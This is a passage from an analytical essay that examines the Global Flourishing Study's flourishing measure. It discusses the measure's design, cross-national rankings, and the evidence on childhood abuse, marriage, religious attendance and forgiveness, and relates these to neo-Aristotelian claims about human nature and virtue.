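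This is hard to reconcile with VanderWeele's own view of character. In the programme's introduction to its approach, he argues that good character is what makes happiness and meaning genuinely good, and that a person who has done something evil and is happy about it is in a worse state than one who is sad and regrets it. If two such wrongdoers answer ten of the questions identically, but the happy one gives 9 to both happiness questions and the remorseful one gives 3 to both, the happy one scores a full point higher. Remorse would probably also lower the other's character ratings, which would widen the gap.

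A rule closer to VanderWeele's view might count happiness only to the extent that a person has good character, for instance by multiplying the two scores instead of adding them. That would require a far better measure of character than two self-ratings, and readers who disagreed with him about wicked happy people would reject the results. The plain average is easy to understand and to separate into its component scores. VanderWeele recommends reporting the domains separately, which is nearly always better for questions about human nature.

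### What the financial questions change

In the GFS article, VanderWeele and colleagues take no firm position on whether financial security is part of well-being or a cause of it. They list the countries in order of their average scores both with and without the two financial questions, and use the twelve-question version for the rest of their main results. Three of the 22 countries and territories change places like this:

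| | Position without financial questions | Position with them | Mean without | Mean with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 16th | 11th | 7.17 | 7.12 |
| Brazil | 9th | 15th | 7.63 | 7.02 |
| India | 12th | 19th | 7.43 | 6.87 |

Hong Kong rises five places when the two financial questions are included. Its average falls slightly, but other averages fall further. The average answer to these questions, calculated from the published means, was nearly 7 in Hong Kong and about 4 in Brazil and India. Adding the two questions to the other ten moves Brazil from well above Hong Kong to below it.

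Indonesia ranks first and Japan last in both lists, but the positions in the middle change because the averages there are so close. With the financial questions included, only a tenth of a point separates Hong Kong in 11th place from Brazil in 15th.

More data could not show which of the two lists is right, because choosing between them means deciding whether security is part of living well or only makes it possible. By VanderWeele's criteria, security should be left out. In 2017 he called the shorter measure "conceptually more satisfactory", but suggested that the longer one might be better in practice because it gives more information about whether a good life will last.

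Ordinary people's ideas of flourishing are relevant here, but they don't decide the matter either. For *An exploration of perceptions of flourishing and social determinants of health*, researchers asked students training as doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners what flourishing meant to them. The students spoke of doing well in several parts of life, of personal growth, and of a balance between happiness and success. None of them mentioned a need to thrive financially, even those the researchers classed as at high social risk. This seems to favour the shorter measure, but people training for a health profession may expect a secure income later, and students who didn't mention money may still think it relevant. Growth and balance, which the students did mention, have no question of their own among the twelve.

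VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating either list as a ranking. Translation may change what a question means, people in different countries may use a 0-to-10 scale differently, some people answered an interviewer while others filled in a web form, and the fieldwork took place at different times of year. Small effects of this kind would be enough to change the order. If greater modesty led people in Hong Kong to rate themselves one point lower on the two character questions, Hong Kong would drop from 11th to 17th in the longer list.

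### Checking the questions

Many people had a say in the GFS questionnaire as a whole. VanderWeele and colleagues describe eight phases of development. The team chose core questions on well-being, religion and demographics, and asked specialists around the world for more. Scholars from many disciplines and experts in multicultural surveys and translation commented on a draft. Over 150 scholars responded to an open invitation to comment. Gallup's designers refined the questions further and adapted them so that people could answer without an interviewer. Finally, translators put the questions into other languages, and scholars in several of the countries confirmed that the translations kept the original meaning.

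The consultation produced a survey that covers much more than the six domains, and other researchers can group its questions differently. But the twelve questions in the flourishing score kept the wording VanderWeele gave them in 2017, so the consultation is better evidence of wide agreement about the survey than about the score.

The team involved members of the public near the end of the process, through pilots and cognitive interviews in every participating country. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks people how they understood a question and arrived at their answer. This is the right way to find out, for example, whether "promote good" suggests charity in Kenya and good manners in Japan, or whether the question about purpose puzzles people with no religion. VanderWeele and colleagues refer readers to separate reports for the changes at each stage. They caution that, even after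 this testing, people in different countries interpret the items somewhat differently.

Most published tests instead examine the measure's psychometric properties, such as whether answers to related questions go together and whether the questions fall into the expected groups. Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele (2019), in *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings*, tested the ten-question and twelve-question versions this way with 8,873 people in the United States, China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* looks at how all twelve answers are connected in the GFS countries. The hypothesis was that the connections would be positive everywhere but differ in strength between countries.

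Tests like these can reveal a badly worded question, but they can't show whether a question that passes belongs in a measure of flourishing. Suppose someone sympathetic to Callicles replaced the character questions with "I usually get what I want from other people" and "Nobody gets the better of me". The answers might correlate with each other, and also with happiness and freedom from financial worry. The new questions would then pass without measuring good character.

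Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely answers to different questions move together, has a maximum of 1, but a very high value is not always a good sign. For the ten questions that don't concern finances, alpha is 0.96 in Hong Kong and 0.76 in Egypt. The good things in life may be more closely connected in Hong Kong, or more people there may have settled on a number and repeated it down the page. Either would raise alpha, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from alpha alone.

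Fowers, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Questioning Contemporary Universalist Approaches to Human Flourishing*, find the same overreliance on psychometrics across the field. They examined how the eight most widely documented measures of flourishing were developed and what evidence supported them, and found three faults in all eight. The designers had relied on intuition, whether they started from earlier literature, their own idea of flourishing or the assumption that it is the opposite of mental illness. Almost all the supporting studies were psychometric, with little evidence that a measure fitted a theory or a culture. The designers also presented their measures, openly or by implication, as suitable for people everywhere. Novak (2022), in *A Close Analysis of 8 Prominent Measures of Flourishing*, compared eight instruments question by question and found significant differences between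 them, so two teams may both report results on flourishing after asking about different things.

This criticism applies only partly to VanderWeele, who relies on more than intuition. He states his criteria and has connected his domains to an account of human nature. However, the 2017 article gives the list without that account. An account that came after the list and arrives at the same list supports it less than one that came first and could have led to a different list. The complaint about universality also has some force, although the GFS article is more careful than most to limit its conclusions to the places studied.

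In *Can a Theory of Human Flourishing be Formulated?*, Fowers, Novak and colleagues (2024) propose that research start from a theory. They take the first steps towards a systematic, broadly Aristotelian theory of flourishing and derive hypotheses from it for researchers to test. They also point out that psychologists have offered no theoretical basis for claiming either that flourishing is the same everywhere or that it varies with culture. Starting from a theory makes it easier to see what a questionnaire leaves out. If justice is central to living well according to the theory, then a questionnaire with no questions about how people treat those they have power over has an obvious gap, however well its answers correlate. This approach still involves value judgments, but critics can find them in the theory. The drawback for a neo-Aristotelian is that results from a questionnaire built on Aristotle's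 ideas would be less independent as evidence for those ideas.

### The dispute over theology

The longest public argument about who decides what flourishing is has taken place in the journal *SSM – Mental Health*. In a 2022 special issue, Sarah Willen, Abigail Fisher Williamson and Colleen Walsh called for a more critical and interdisciplinary discussion of flourishing research, including the Harvard programme's. They had interviewed people in the US Midwest about what flourishing meant to them. Such interviews let people bring up topics that questionnaire designers did not think to include.

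The Harvard group replied a year later in *Flourishing in critical dialogue* (VanderWeele, Case and colleagues, 2023). They fully accept that the field needs more qualitative work and more attention to cultural differences, power and justice, but they maintain that there is common ground. *A Critical Look at Flourishing* (VanderWeele, 2023), a summary for general readers, claims "considerable cross-cultural consensus" on character as well as on flourishing. The significance of that consensus depends on how specific it is, since most cultures may well admire courage but they disagree about which causes call for it.

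In *Who gets to define flourishing?*, Willen, Williamson and Walsh (2025) welcome the areas of agreement but say that the reply and the group's more recent work make their main concern more evident. They believe religious values have become entangled with the Harvard programme's empirical methods. They argue that if religious commitments shape the concepts and measures, those commitments will inevitably influence the findings and policy advice, and that anyone who uses the instruments should know this.

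Religion may have influenced the questionnaire indirectly, although none of the twelve questions mentions it. VanderWeele left spiritual well-being out because people disagree about it, and an economist with no religious beliefs could have written most of the list. But VanderWeele and colleagues divide mental well-being into emotional, cognitive and volitional parts, following a traditional division of the mind into emotions, intellect and will, for which they cite Thomas Aquinas as well as modern psychologists and philosophers. The four basic virtues they emphasize also have a long Christian history, although they are older than Christianity.

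VanderWeele has been open about these connections when writing for religious readers. He wrote *Empirical Science Can't Define Flourishing* for the Global Faculty Initiative, which brings Christian theology into conversation with academic disciplines. In it he says that the sciences can help work out what a definition of flourishing amounts to in actual human life, though perhaps not supply the definition itself. He describes this as a service to theology, and sees making academic disciplines better at it as part of redeeming them. Another Global Faculty Initiative document raises the questions of how arguments from natural law, the idea that human reason can recognize basic goods, could persuade people who are not Christians, and how far VanderWeele's two criteria might help build agreement on such goods.

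The criteria interest people with a theological project, and the critics are right that users of the measure should know this. But this doesn't show that the measure is biased. A Christian looking for goods that everyone can recognize and a secular official looking for a list that will offend nobody might well choose the same five domains. To show bias, a critic needs to identify a question or result that a different starting point would have changed.

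In an earlier version of the criticism, quoted in Common Good's *What Does Human Character Have to Do with Human Flourishing*, the critic objects that some researchers define virtue in a Western and generally Christian way, and gives as examples studies claiming that married people and members of religious communities are more likely to flourish. But those claims are about causes of flourishing, and a researcher could arrive at them with an entirely secular definition of virtue. The Harvard group, in its response, calls this part of the critique "less cogent".

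The critics have a stronger case about what counts as evidence of character. VanderWeele argues that religious community improves character, citing experiments in which encouraging people to pray increased their forgiveness, gratitude and trust. Many nonreligious people would also consider these virtues, but someone who admired pride and independence would not, and might have looked for different effects.

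Religious belief probably also affects answers to the question about purpose. A religious upbringing often gives people a ready answer to what their life is for, so believers may find it easier to agree that they understand their purpose, even if their lives are no more worthwhile than other people's. Or they may understand something that others don't. Cognitive interviews with believers and non-believers who gave the same answer would help show what each group meant by it.

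Long and Gregg, in *Towards the Measurement of Flourishing in Religious Communities*, recommend that surveys of Christian congregations be openly informed by theology, with care about the limits of measuring what is sacred. Respondents in those congregations mostly share the designers' convictions, but respondents across the 22 countries of the GFS do not, so its designers have to show that their results don't depend on their own convictions. The GFS data are open to other researchers, so a sceptic can drop the questions on character and purpose and see which results change. But the sceptic can't use those data to learn how people would have answered the questions that a Confucian, or Callicles, would have asked instead.

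## What cross-national surveys show about human beings

Thompson's naturalist stopped regarding the jellyfish as deformed after finding the same anatomy on a distant reef. The GFS allows a similar comparison for human beings, because Gallup asked the same questions in countries with very different religions, incomes and family customs. If a pattern holds in Japan, Kenya and Brazil, local custom is less likely to explain it. Three patterns in the first wave resemble claims about human beings as such: that childhood abuse harms them, that they do better married, and that they do better with religious practice.

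### How the first wave worked

Gallup surveyed only adults and collected most of the answers in 2023. Samples ranged from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. VanderWeele and colleagues weighted the answers so that each sample would resemble its country's adult population. They chose countries where fieldwork was feasible, aiming to cover as many of the world's people as possible and to include a variety of regions, cultures and religions, so the countries are not a random sample. The 22 places contain nearly half the world's population, or nearly two-thirds with mainland China, which joined later.

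None of the 22 GFS countries is low-income. In Gallup's separate World Poll for 2023, people in these countries rated their lives at 5.91 on average, against 5.60 across all 142 countries polled, so the GFS may slightly over-represent countries where people rate their lives highly. VanderWeele and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the countries they studied and warn that results may differ where there is more conflict or hardship.

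All the answers are self-reports, and the researchers measured many qualities with a single question each, which may miss part of what they wanted to measure.

VanderWeele and colleagues analysed each country separately and then combined the results by random-effects meta-analysis. This method allows each country to have its own true value, and estimates the average of those values and how much they vary. Israel and India count about equally in the average, although India has well over a hundred times as many people, so a pooled figure describes the average country better than the average human being. VanderWeele and colleagues also ran the analyses with countries weighted by population.

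The researchers chose meta-analysis partly to avoid assuming that people everywhere use the questions in the same way. If everyone in Japan marked themselves two points too low, the difference between married and unmarried Japanese people would stay the same. Each pooled average also has a prediction interval, the range in which the average for another similar country would probably fall. For married people, it runs from 6.19 to 8.16. This range is far wider than the gap between married and single people in the pooled results, so knowing where someone lives would usually help more in guessing their score than knowing whether they are married.

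### Childhood abuse

In 21 countries, all but Israel, the survey asked people whether anyone had physically or sexually abused them when they were growing up, and 14 per cent said yes. VanderWeele and colleagues related adult flourishing scores to all the childhood questions at once, including those on family finances, health, relationships with parents and religious attendance. Other things being equal, people who reported abuse scored 0.34 points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.40).

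The result is more striking for its consistency across countries than for its size. VanderWeele and colleagues estimated the proportion of countries in which each association was stronger than a tenth of a point, after allowing for chance error in the national figures. The estimate was 100 per cent for abuse and for no other childhood factor. It was 91 per cent both for severe money problems in childhood and for feeling like an outsider in one's family.

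A difference of 0.34 points is small on a scale where the standard deviation within countries runs from 1.3 to 2.0. But the analysis may understate the harm, because it holds constant some things that abuse can cause. A woman whose father beat her will probably report a bad relationship with him and may have felt like an outsider at home. The analysis adjusts for both, so the 0.34 leaves out any harm that abuse does through them.

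It is a further question whether abuse causes the lower scores. Parents who drink heavily, for example, might be more violent and also cause their children other lasting troubles. To see how strong such a hidden factor would have to be, VanderWeele and colleagues calculated an E-value, a measure that VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. The calculation starts from a risk ratio, RR, the number of times as common an outcome is in one group as in another. For a risk ratio above 1, the formula is:

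E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A difference of 0.34 points converts to a risk ratio of about 1.22, which gives an E-value of 1.74. Heavy drinking could account for the whole difference if it were about 1.74 times as common in the homes of abused children as in other homes and made a low adult score about 1.74 times as likely, after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis. One association could be weaker only if the other were stronger. Two associations of 1.64 would be enough to make the confidence interval reach zero.

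VanderWeele and colleagues call some of their childhood results, including this one, moderately robust. Heavy drinking or an inherited tendency to depression could easily be twice as common in violent homes, but it is less obvious that either would raise the risk of a low score by three-quarters after adjustment for poverty, poor health and bad relations with parents. An E-value measures only how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain the result, and can't rule one out.

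The other difficulty is that people's present well-being may affect what they remember. A miserable man of fifty may search his past for a cause and recall as abuse a beating that his contented brother has forgotten. VanderWeele and colleagues reply that this could explain the whole result only if the effect of present well-being on people's reports were at least as strong as the observed association. That is fair, but the association isn't large, so the bias wouldn't have to be large either. Bias could also run in the opposite direction if the people who suffered most would rather not tell an interviewer.

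*Flourishing in Early Adulthood Among Victimized Children* draws on a study that followed 2,232 British twins, born in 1994 and 1995, to the age of 18. The researchers recorded abuse, neglect, bullying and domestic violence when the children were between 5 and 12, so they didn't have to rely on memory later. Compared with those who had suffered one kind of victimization, those who had suffered two or more were less likely at 18 to see their own social status as high, and more likely to show faster biological ageing. Yet over a third of the 558 victimized children did well on at least one measure in each of four areas: social life, education, physical health and mental well-being. Their doing well doesn't refute the judgment that abuse harms human beings, just as a bobcat that never breeds doesn't refute the judgment that bobcats breed in spring.

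Of the three candidate judgments, this one has the best support. As with neglect, any defect it points to is in the adult. It also bears, less directly, on the earlier example of affectionate care. People who had a good relationship with their mother scored 0.18 points higher as adults, and the figure for fathers was 0.12. But the estimate for mothers ranged from 0.63 in Indonesia to −0.14 in Israel, where the confidence interval includes zero. The first wave thus gives more consistent evidence that cruelty damages children than that a good relationship with a parent does them further good once cruelty is accounted for.

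### Marriage

Pooled across the countries, married people average 7.34, widowed people 7.17, people who have never married 6.92, divorced people 6.85 and separated people 6.77. In India, however, married people score 0.39 points lower than single people, and in Tanzania 0.35 points lower, and neither difference looks like chance. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, so as a claim about averages, "human beings do better married" is false for a large part of humanity, at least on this measure.

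Age may explain some of this, because the comparison doesn't adjust for it. Single people are usually younger than married people. In Tanzania scores mostly fall with age, and in India they are somewhat higher among the young and the old than among people in between. Students, most of whom are presumably single, also outscore employees in both countries. So single Indians and Tanzanians may be doing well because they are young rather than because they are single. In countries such as Brazil and Sweden, where scores tend to rise with age, married people may score higher partly because they are older. Cheerful and healthy people may also find it easier to marry. VanderWeele and colleagues think marriage contributes to well-being, but they base this on other research, both longitudinal and experimental, and call their own comparison purely descriptive.

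A defender of the judgment might say that something interferes with marriage in India and Tanzania. Perhaps families arrange matches too early, or wives carry too much of the work. A sceptic could also blame interference for the results in the other countries, where housing, taxes and dinner invitations often favour couples, and single people may do worse for that reason. The defender and the sceptic can both accept every figure, because averages can't show what counts as interference, just as they couldn't for Thompson's bobcats.

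The data fit better with a more modest judgment, that human beings form lasting attachments and suffer when these break. In nearly every country, married people score higher than divorced or separated people, though the gap between married and divorced people ranges from 0.92 points in Israel to an uncertain 0.10 in Argentina. This judgment is more plausible as a description of the human life form, and it no longer implies anything about people who never marry. It still isn't secure, because an unhappy temperament could lead to both divorce and a low score.

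### Religious services

The pattern for religious attendance is steeper and more regular. The average score rises at each step:

| Attendance at religious services | Average flourishing score |
|---|---|
| Never | 6.86 |
| A few times a year | 7.08 |
| One to three times a month | 7.21 |
| Once a week | 7.42 |
| More than once a week | 7.67 |

Frequent attenders score at least as high on average as people who never attend in all 22 places. The gap is 2.33 points in Hong Kong but only 0.15 in India, where the confidence interval just includes zero. Adults who remember attending weekly at age 12 also score higher, by 0.27 points after adjustment for other childhood factors. The estimates for childhood attendance are slightly negative in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania, though each is compatible with no association. However, people who attend services report slightly more pain and suffering.

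People in richer countries often report less meaning and poorer relationships than people in middle-income ones. VanderWeele and colleagues think it quite possible that the decline of religion is a large part of the reason, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from their data.

These results don't establish that "the human being worships", the premise Thompson's rule would need to conclude that a person who doesn't worship is defective. They show a difference between averages, and 37 per cent of the people in the sample never attend services. If a lower average were enough to make the members of a group defective, unemployed people would be defective, since they average 6.51 against 7.20 for employees. So would the 602 people who gave their gender as "other". Their average of 6.09 is imprecise because there are so few of them, but it is lower than that of any group in the table. For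 both groups, how other people treat them is at least as likely an explanation as anything wrong with them.

The scores of frequent attenders and people who never attend also overlap a great deal. Suppose that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6, a middling figure for these countries. Even with the gap of 0.81 points between the averages, a randomly chosen non-attender would score higher than a randomly chosen frequent attender about 36 per cent of the time, so it would often be wrong to infer from non-attendance that someone has a poor life.

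Even if attending religious services does people good, the benefit may come from belonging to a group. Services bring people together every week, give them shared songs and stories, and put them in touch with neighbours who will help when they are ill. If that is what helps, a person can get the same benefit from a trade union or a large family. The difference between Hong Kong and India suggests that the benefit depends on the setting, or on who attends there. Attendance is also not the same as religion, since a devout woman who prays only at home counts as never attending, and an atheist who sings in a church choir counts as attending every week.

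The most serious obstacle to judging people by these averages is practical reason. A man who stays away from the mosque or church because he thinks its teaching is false is acting on a reason. Anyone who thinks he has what Foot calls a defect of the will must show that the teaching is true, or that he ought to attend without believing it. An average score isn't evidence for or against either claim. Believers should agree, because few of them would stop worshipping if the 0.81-point gap turned out to favour people who don't attend.

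### Signs of good character that come apart

In the Global Flourishing Study (GFS), the outward signs of virtue often move in opposite directions, so a researcher can't use any one of them to represent the rest. This makes it harder to test with the survey whether human beings need the virtues as oaks need roots. The clearest case of this divergence is among people who reported abuse in childhood.

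Nakamura, Woodberry and colleagues (2025) found in *Childhood predictors of volunteering across 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study* that people who reported childhood abuse were 16 per cent more likely than others to have volunteered for an organization in the past month. A companion paper, *Childhood predictors of charitable giving and helping across 22 countries* (Nakamura, Woodberry and colleagues, 2025), reports that they were also 11 per cent more likely to have given money to charity and 11 per cent more likely to have helped a stranger. These two associations were strongest in Japan, where people who reported abuse were 58 per cent more likely to have given and 59 per cent more likely to have helped. There was little evidence in any country that abuse was associated with less giving or helping.

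In *Sociodemographic variation and childhood predictors of showing love and care for others*, Lee, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) analysed how often people said they show someone in their life that they love or care for them. People who reported childhood abuse scored 0.09 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence for this association was strong only in Kenya, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa, and in the United States people who reported abuse scored higher. According to VanderWeele and colleagues, childhood abuse also tended to go with less gratitude, less hope and less ability to wait for a greater reward, but was not associated with forgiveness.

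Suffering may plausibly make some people quick to notice a stranger's trouble while making it harder for them to be close to anyone. A more mundane explanation is that people who are willing to tell an interviewer about abuse may also be more willing to report their donations. The E-values for giving and helping are 1.45 and 1.47, lower than for the flourishing score, so a weaker hidden factor could explain those associations. Nakamura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that linked early stress to less helpful behaviour in adulthood, work that linked childhood trauma to greater empathy, and other work that found no association.

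The signs of good character also diverge by age and gender. People over 80 are 60 per cent more likely than people under 25 to have given to charity, after adjustment for their childhoods, but 29 per cent less likely to have helped a stranger. Women report showing love more often than men in every country, yet across the countries as a whole they are 13 per cent less likely to have volunteered. Whether a researcher ranked women or men higher would therefore depend on which behaviour she took as the mark of good character. Opportunity probably matters a great deal. An old man who rarely leaves his flat meets few strangers, and a mother of three may have no free evening to volunteer.

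Neo-Aristotelians can reply that counting people's deeds doesn't measure their virtue. Someone can give to charity out of vanity, and a kind person can go a month without meeting anyone in need. That seems right, but if so, a correlation between volunteering and happiness isn't evidence that generous people live well either.

If the association between childhood abuse and volunteering is causal, abuse makes some people more public-spirited. But as with the spectacles in the earlier example, this benefit wouldn't show that abuse has a role in how human beings come to be generous.

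### Whether Indonesia can be compared with Japan

Without the financial questions, Indonesia has the highest average flourishing score, 8.47, and Japan the lowest, 5.93. The difference of 2.54 points is more than seven times the one associated with childhood abuse. The real difference in flourishing may not be that large, because Indonesians and Japanese people with equally good lives might answer the questions differently.

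Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they usually distinguish three levels of it:

| Level | What is the same in each country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | How much each answer changes when the underlying quality changes | Associations with other things |
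| Scalar | The answer given by people with the same underlying level | Averages |

Researchers need scalar invariance to compare Indonesia with Japan. Wȩziak-Białowolska and colleagues tested the flourishing questions in five countries, which did not include Indonesia or Japan. They found configural and metric invariance but only partial scalar invariance, which means that only some of the questions had the same starting point in all five countries. They took this as evidence that the measure is culturally universal, which is a generous reading of a partial result.

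Japan's low scores may reflect more than a habit of choosing the middle of the scale, since VanderWeele and colleagues point out that the same pattern appears in questions with only two possible answers. But modesty and differences in what a word means can affect answers to yes-or-no questions too. Japan comes last of all 22 places on 20 of the study's 47 indicators, including self-rated physical health. Yet it has one of the highest life expectancies in the world, and it does comparatively well on pain in the same study.

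Indonesia comes first on 14 indicators, including trust. But *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* cites another set of surveys in which only 4.6 per cent of Indonesians agreed that most people can be trusted, compared with 62.8 per cent of Swedes. The questions differ, so both results may be correct, but either alone would give a very misleading picture of how Indonesians regard one another.

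The question about showing love illustrates how this can happen. Lee and colleagues note that Gallup's translators had to express "love or care" in 46 languages, and that the Hindi *pyaar* and the Spanish *amor* probably have different associations from the English word. The average score is 9.05 in the Philippines, 6.52 in Hong Kong and 5.96 in Japan. Lee and colleagues also cite research finding that fathers whom outsiders had described as stern and inexpressive showed their children warmth in ways other than words. Such a father might give himself a 4 because he thinks the question is about putting love into words, which he never does.

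The cognitive interviews provide some reassurance, because people across the countries understood the questions tested in broadly similar ways. But the interviews covered only some of the questions, including the one on worthwhile activities and the one on giving up happiness now for more later.

*The psychometric network* examines how answers to the twelve questions are connected. For each of the 66 pairs of questions, the researchers calculated a partial correlation, the association that remains after taking the other ten answers into account. In the pooled results, 51 pairs had a clearly positive connection. No pair had a clearly negative one, either in the pooled results or in any single country. This is mild evidence that the goods of human life support one another. However, a general habit of giving high or low answers could produce some of the same pattern, and a model that included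 such a habit fitted the data almost as well, although the researchers had technical trouble estimating it.

The strength of the connections varied by country, and a model that gave each country its own network fitted much better than one that imposed the same network on all of them. Mental health and happiness had a partial correlation of 0.36 in Australia, 0.03 in Tanzania and zero in Nigeria. This could mean either that Australians are more inclined than Nigerians to treat the two questions as nearly the same, or that good mental health really has less to do with feeling happy in Nigeria. Different networks make it risky to assume that one number summarizes the same thing in every country, though they don't prove that people understood the questions differently.

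The network results on character are the most relevant to the philosophers. In the pooled network, neither character question had a direct positive connection with life satisfaction, and only the one about promoting good had a connection with happiness, which was very slight. The simple correlations were all positive, from 0.26 to 0.36. The researchers suggest that the link may be indirect, through meaning and purpose. People who say they promote good also tend to say that they understand their purpose and do worthwhile things, and people who find their activities worthwhile tend to be satisfied. An Aristotelian might welcome this explanation, since it fits the idea that good people are happy because they value what they do. But everyone answered all twelve questions at about the same time, so satisfaction could equally lead to a sense of purpose, which could then lead people to think well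 of their own character.

### From frequency to defect

Surveys like the GFS are very well suited to testing claims about most people. In the first wave, 89 per cent of adults remembered a good relationship with their mother and 80 per cent a good one with their father. This is evidence against the view that most human childhoods are loveless, unless many of these memories are mistaken or the countries not surveyed are very different.

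A pattern that recurs in countries as different as Sweden and Nigeria matters for claims about the human life form, but the countries surveyed are not independent cases. All of them have schools, money and mass media, and Christianity or Islam has influenced most of them for centuries. A pattern can recur because the countries share modern conditions. Unemployed people, for instance, score lower than employees in nearly every country in the study, by 1.50 points in the United States and a barely detectable 0.09 in Kenya. Yet human beings lived without employers for most of their history, so having a job can hardly be part of the human life form. Studies of foraging or herding societies would help to separate the effects of human nature from those of modern life.

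Role claims need evidence about causes, but the first wave mostly helps researchers decide what to investigate. The childhood analyses at least concern events that came before the adult scores. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses for wave 1* describes their common preregistered plan, which made it harder for researchers to pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. The comparisons by marriage and attendance don't show whether these came before or after the differences in scores. The later waves, the subject of *Cohort update*, survey the same people again and so can begin to show that order.

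A defect claim also requires a fact about an individual. The GFS surveyed over two hundred thousand people, but it records their answers without the reasons for their behavior. A man who reports that he gave nothing to charity last month may be stingy, or he may have had nothing to give.

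## Follow-up studies and trials of whether good character benefits its possessor

In *On Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse holds that the virtues benefit the people who have them. She compares this claim to a doctor's advice to stop smoking, exercise and drink in moderation. The doctor doesn't promise that a patient who follows it will live to ninety, and knows that some heavy smokers will. The advice is still right, because no other way of living offers a better chance of a long and healthy life. Hursthouse thinks virtue is likewise the best bet for someone who wants to flourish, even though courage may get a person killed and some scoundrels do very well.

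Hursthouse claims that good character reliably benefits its possessor, and a few unhappy virtuous people can't refute that. Large samples can test it, because good and bad luck should roughly even out. But she is comparing whole ways of living. One alternative to honesty is to tell the truth except when a lie would be useful and nobody would find out, and people who live that way are hard to identify with a questionnaire. Her claim is also about settled character, which takes years to form, and about flourishing in the philosophers' sense. The available studies mostly measure a single trait for a year or two, or change it for a few weeks.

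### Measuring the trait first

If a single survey shows that forgiving people are happier than unforgiving ones, forgiving may have made them happier, happy people may find it easier to forgive, or something else, such as a gentle family, may have caused both.

A follow-up study measures forgiveness first and happiness later, say after a year. The order alone doesn't settle much, because people who were happy last year are usually happy this year too. Researchers therefore also adjust for how happy people were at the start. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

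later happiness = a + b × forgiveness + c × earlier happiness + d × background + error

Here b is the average difference in later happiness between forgiving and unforgiving people who started out equally happy and had similar backgrounds. If forgiveness were only a result of being happy, b should be close to zero.

But b can also be close to zero when forgiveness does people a lot of good. A woman who forgave her brother ten years ago may have been happier ever since. The first survey records her as forgiving and happy, and a year later she is just as happy. Once the researchers adjust for her earlier happiness, the result no longer shows the benefit. This is a particular problem for testing Hursthouse's claim, because a settled character has had years to produce its effects before anyone measures it. The adjusted figure shows only whether forgiving people become happier relative to others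 during the study, not whether forgiveness has been good for them overall.

The estimate may be too high without the adjustment, because it includes the effects of having been happy already, and too low with it. Researchers often report both estimates.

### Forgiveness a year later

Gallup surveyed the GFS participants again in 2024. According to Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public*, anyone can now use the data from the first two waves, but researchers must register their analysis plans before using the third. *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists published two-wave analyses of forgiveness, life balance, suffering and charitable giving.

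The forgiveness analysis is a good test case because many people regard a readiness to forgive as a virtue. *Longitudinal associations of dispositional forgivingness with multidimensional well-being* (Cowden, Worthington and colleagues, 2026) used a first-wave question about how often people had forgiven those who hurt them. It compared 56 second-wave outcomes between people who answered "often" or "always" and the quarter who answered "rarely" or "never". The analysis covered 23 countries and territories, including mainland China.

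They analysed each outcome in two ways. One version adjusted for people's background, including age, education, marriage, religious attendance and childhood. The other also adjusted for their other answers in the first wave, which the researchers had condensed into seven summary variables. The table gives some of the differences between forgiving and unforgiving people, in standard deviations:

| Outcome in the second wave | Adjusted for background | Also adjusted for earlier answers |
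|---|---|---|
| Flourishing score | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Happiness | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Understanding one's purpose | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Contentment with relationships | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Physical health | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Acting to promote good | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Giving up happiness now for more later | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Showing love or care | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gratitude | 0.08 | 0.03 |

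All of these differences are very small. If the standard deviation of the flourishing score is about 1.6 points, 0.07 standard deviations is about 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale, and 0.02 standard deviations is about 0.03 points.

After the fuller adjustment, forgiving people were no happier, healthier or more satisfied a year later than unforgiving people. They still rated themselves slightly higher on other good qualities, such as gratitude and showing love. The 0.02 left in the flourishing score probably comes mostly from its two character questions, since scores on the others barely differ. An Aristotelian may be pleased that one good trait predicts others, but this won't satisfy someone who wants to know what good character does for its possessor besides leading to more good character.

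Cowden and colleagues suggest that the true associations may lie between the two columns, which seems reasonable given how each adjustment can go wrong. If so, good character probably benefits its possessor, but too little for most people to notice in their own lives.

Forgiveness may also have a larger effect than its single survey question shows. People who said in the first wave that they often or always forgave were only 13 per cent more likely than the others to say so in the second. Either many people's readiness to forgive isn't very stable, or one question measures it badly. Bad measurement of this kind usually makes a trait's effects look smaller than they are.

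Cowden and colleagues use the same 13 per cent as a benchmark for hidden factors. They argue that a hidden factor is unlikely to be as strongly related to both forgiveness and a later outcome as forgiveness is to itself a year later. This is less reassuring if the 13 per cent is low only because the question measures forgiveness poorly. A cheerful temperament, for example, might be steadier than people's answers about forgiveness, and could easily be that strongly related to both those answers and the later outcome.

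An Aristotelian could also question whether the top answers describe a virtue. Aristotle thought that a good-tempered person is angry with the right people, at the right time and to the right degree. A woman who always forgives a husband who hits her every month would count as highly forgiving in this analysis, and so would a man who forgives his friends for being late. If forgiveness helps the man and harms the woman, the average effect could be close to zero even though forgiving wisely is good for people.

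For most outcomes, the estimated differences between forgiving and unforgiving people varied only modestly between countries. The number of outcomes on which forgiving people did better by a statistically significant margin varied much more, from 46 of 55 in the United States to 29 in the United Kingdom, five in Nigeria and one in South Africa. These counts depend heavily on how precise the national estimates are. The American sample is by far the largest. Nigeria and the United Kingdom had similar numbers of people in the second wave, but only 8 per cent of Nigerians had said that they rarely or never forgave, so the Nigerian results rely on a small group of unforgiving people.

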